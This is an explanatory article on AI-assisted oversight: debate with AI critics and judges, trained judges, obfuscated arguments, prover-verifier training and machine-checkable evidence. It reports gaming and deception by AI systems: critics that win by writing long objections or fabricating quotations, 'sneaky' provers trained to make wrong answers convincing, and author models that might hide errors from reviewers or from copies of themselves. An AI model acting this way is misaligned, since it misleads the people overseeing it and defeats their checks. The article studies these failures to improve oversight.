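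The critic learned to cheat too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the team limited it to between 50 and 150 words. The limit prevents this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage, so rebuttals may help in training even though they did not improve Elasky's one-off verdicts. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and cite another 2026 experiment in which this happened.

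Developers can also train the judge. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on human verdicts about proofs, then tested it on harder competition proofs. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% before training to 54% after. They also tested it on solutions to problems with a single final answer, where half the solutions had the right answer. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. But Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had mostly learned to spot faults of style, such as a missing justification. A solver trained against such a judge could learn to write justifications that only look complete.

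### Errors that nobody can locate

Long arguments create another problem for debate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If the critic knows which step is wrong, it can name it, and the judge has to check only that step. If the critic can tell only which half of any stretch contains the error, it can still lead the judge to the error in ten rounds of halving, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

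But a critic may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because it contradicts an established result, without knowing where the argument fails. The judge would then have to check about 500 steps on average to find the error. The model that wrote the argument may not know where the error is either, in which case questioning it won't help. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A judge who rejects every argument that a critic says has an error somewhere would also reject sound ones, because a dishonest critic can say that about any argument. Prover-estimator debate, a theoretical proposal from 2025, is meant to reduce the problem, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

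Some correct answers are also hard to defend. The 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of a debate about which word comes next in an unfinished document. A model can predict the word from many small patterns that it can't explain. If another word is easier to argue for, a model rewarded for winning the debate has an incentive to choose that word instead.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

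Another approach is to change the work so that a weaker reviewer can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with primary-school mathematics problems, repeating three steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.
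3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

In either role, a prover always earns a higher reward for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't, so a helpful prover can't gain by making a wrong answer convincing. This rule distinguishes the method from ordinary training on approval, and applying it requires an answer key.

As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though only the small verifier had taken part in the training. They judged the sneaky ones less accurately, so the process also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. Such a model is useful for testing reviewers but risky to keep.

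Training only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to assess. The prover trained to write checkable solutions was less accurate, though still more accurate than the model it started from. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. It gives developers who compete on accuracy an obvious reason not to train for checkability.

The experiment is more than two years old and used easy mathematics, so it is uncertain whether a small model would stand in as well for a human reading a research paper. Kenton and colleagues also tried a cruder way to get tidier work, telling their solver to write short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

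### Evidence that a machine can check

Instead of relying on explanations, an overseer can also ask for something a program can test. For the trial plan, this could be the simulation code, the pilot ratings, the cited passage and the script's tests, and for a mathematical argument, it could be a Lean proof.

The reviewer has to run these checks or have trusted software run them, because a log of passed tests is only more text. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how such records affect AI overseers, using 19 compliance tasks and 4,551 judgements. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible, and the five overseers nearly always caught the errors. More detailed records of the steps taken led some of them to reject more correct work, but did not make them gullible. When the evidence had no labels linking it to the options, the overseers cited the missing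 link in about 60% of their false alarms, so it is worth asking for each piece of evidence to appear next to the claim it supports.

This approach is the most reliable one when the author is more capable than the reviewer, partly because the checking program doesn't share the author's training. As with Lean proofs, someone still has to check that the test measures the right thing. AI critics can help because they can identify problems in the requirement as well as the answer. Debates in Elasky and colleagues' project exposed mismatches between the instructions and the tests in a programming benchmark, which the team then corrected.

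### Can reviewers keep up?

Optimists about AI-assisted review point out that reviewers can improve too, because better models also make better critics. Saunders and colleagues found that as models grew, their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster than the answers became hard to criticise. Overseers also don't need to recognise every good piece of work, because they can reject anything with an unanswered objection and ask for another attempt, which takes little effort. It may also be easier to win a reviewer's approval with honest answers. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, training against a judge overrode the instruction, and the solver went back to solving the problems. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

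Strict rejection works badly when correct answers are rare, for the same reason as with hard proofs. If a model is right 1% of the time, and a reviewer accepts half of its correct answers and only 2% of its wrong ones, about 20% of the accepted answers will be correct.

Sceptics can add that researchers measured all these successes on tasks with known answers, while the work that most needs oversight has no known answers. If a critic, a judge and an author with similar training all overlook the same error, the review looks like a successful one. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is learning to evade its own checks. An author model trying to hide an error could choose one that a copy of itself would miss.

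The optimists have the stronger argument about code and mathematics, where tests and proofs can expose a failing critic. For research plans, safety arguments and other work that can't be checked against a known answer, there is too little evidence to rely on AI critics alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit that any team can run before trusting an AI critic. The team takes past work whose errors are now known and checks whether the critic judges it better than the reviewer does unaided. It then checks whether the reviewer verifies the critic's claims, since a reviewer who simply adopts the critic's verdict adds nothing to it.
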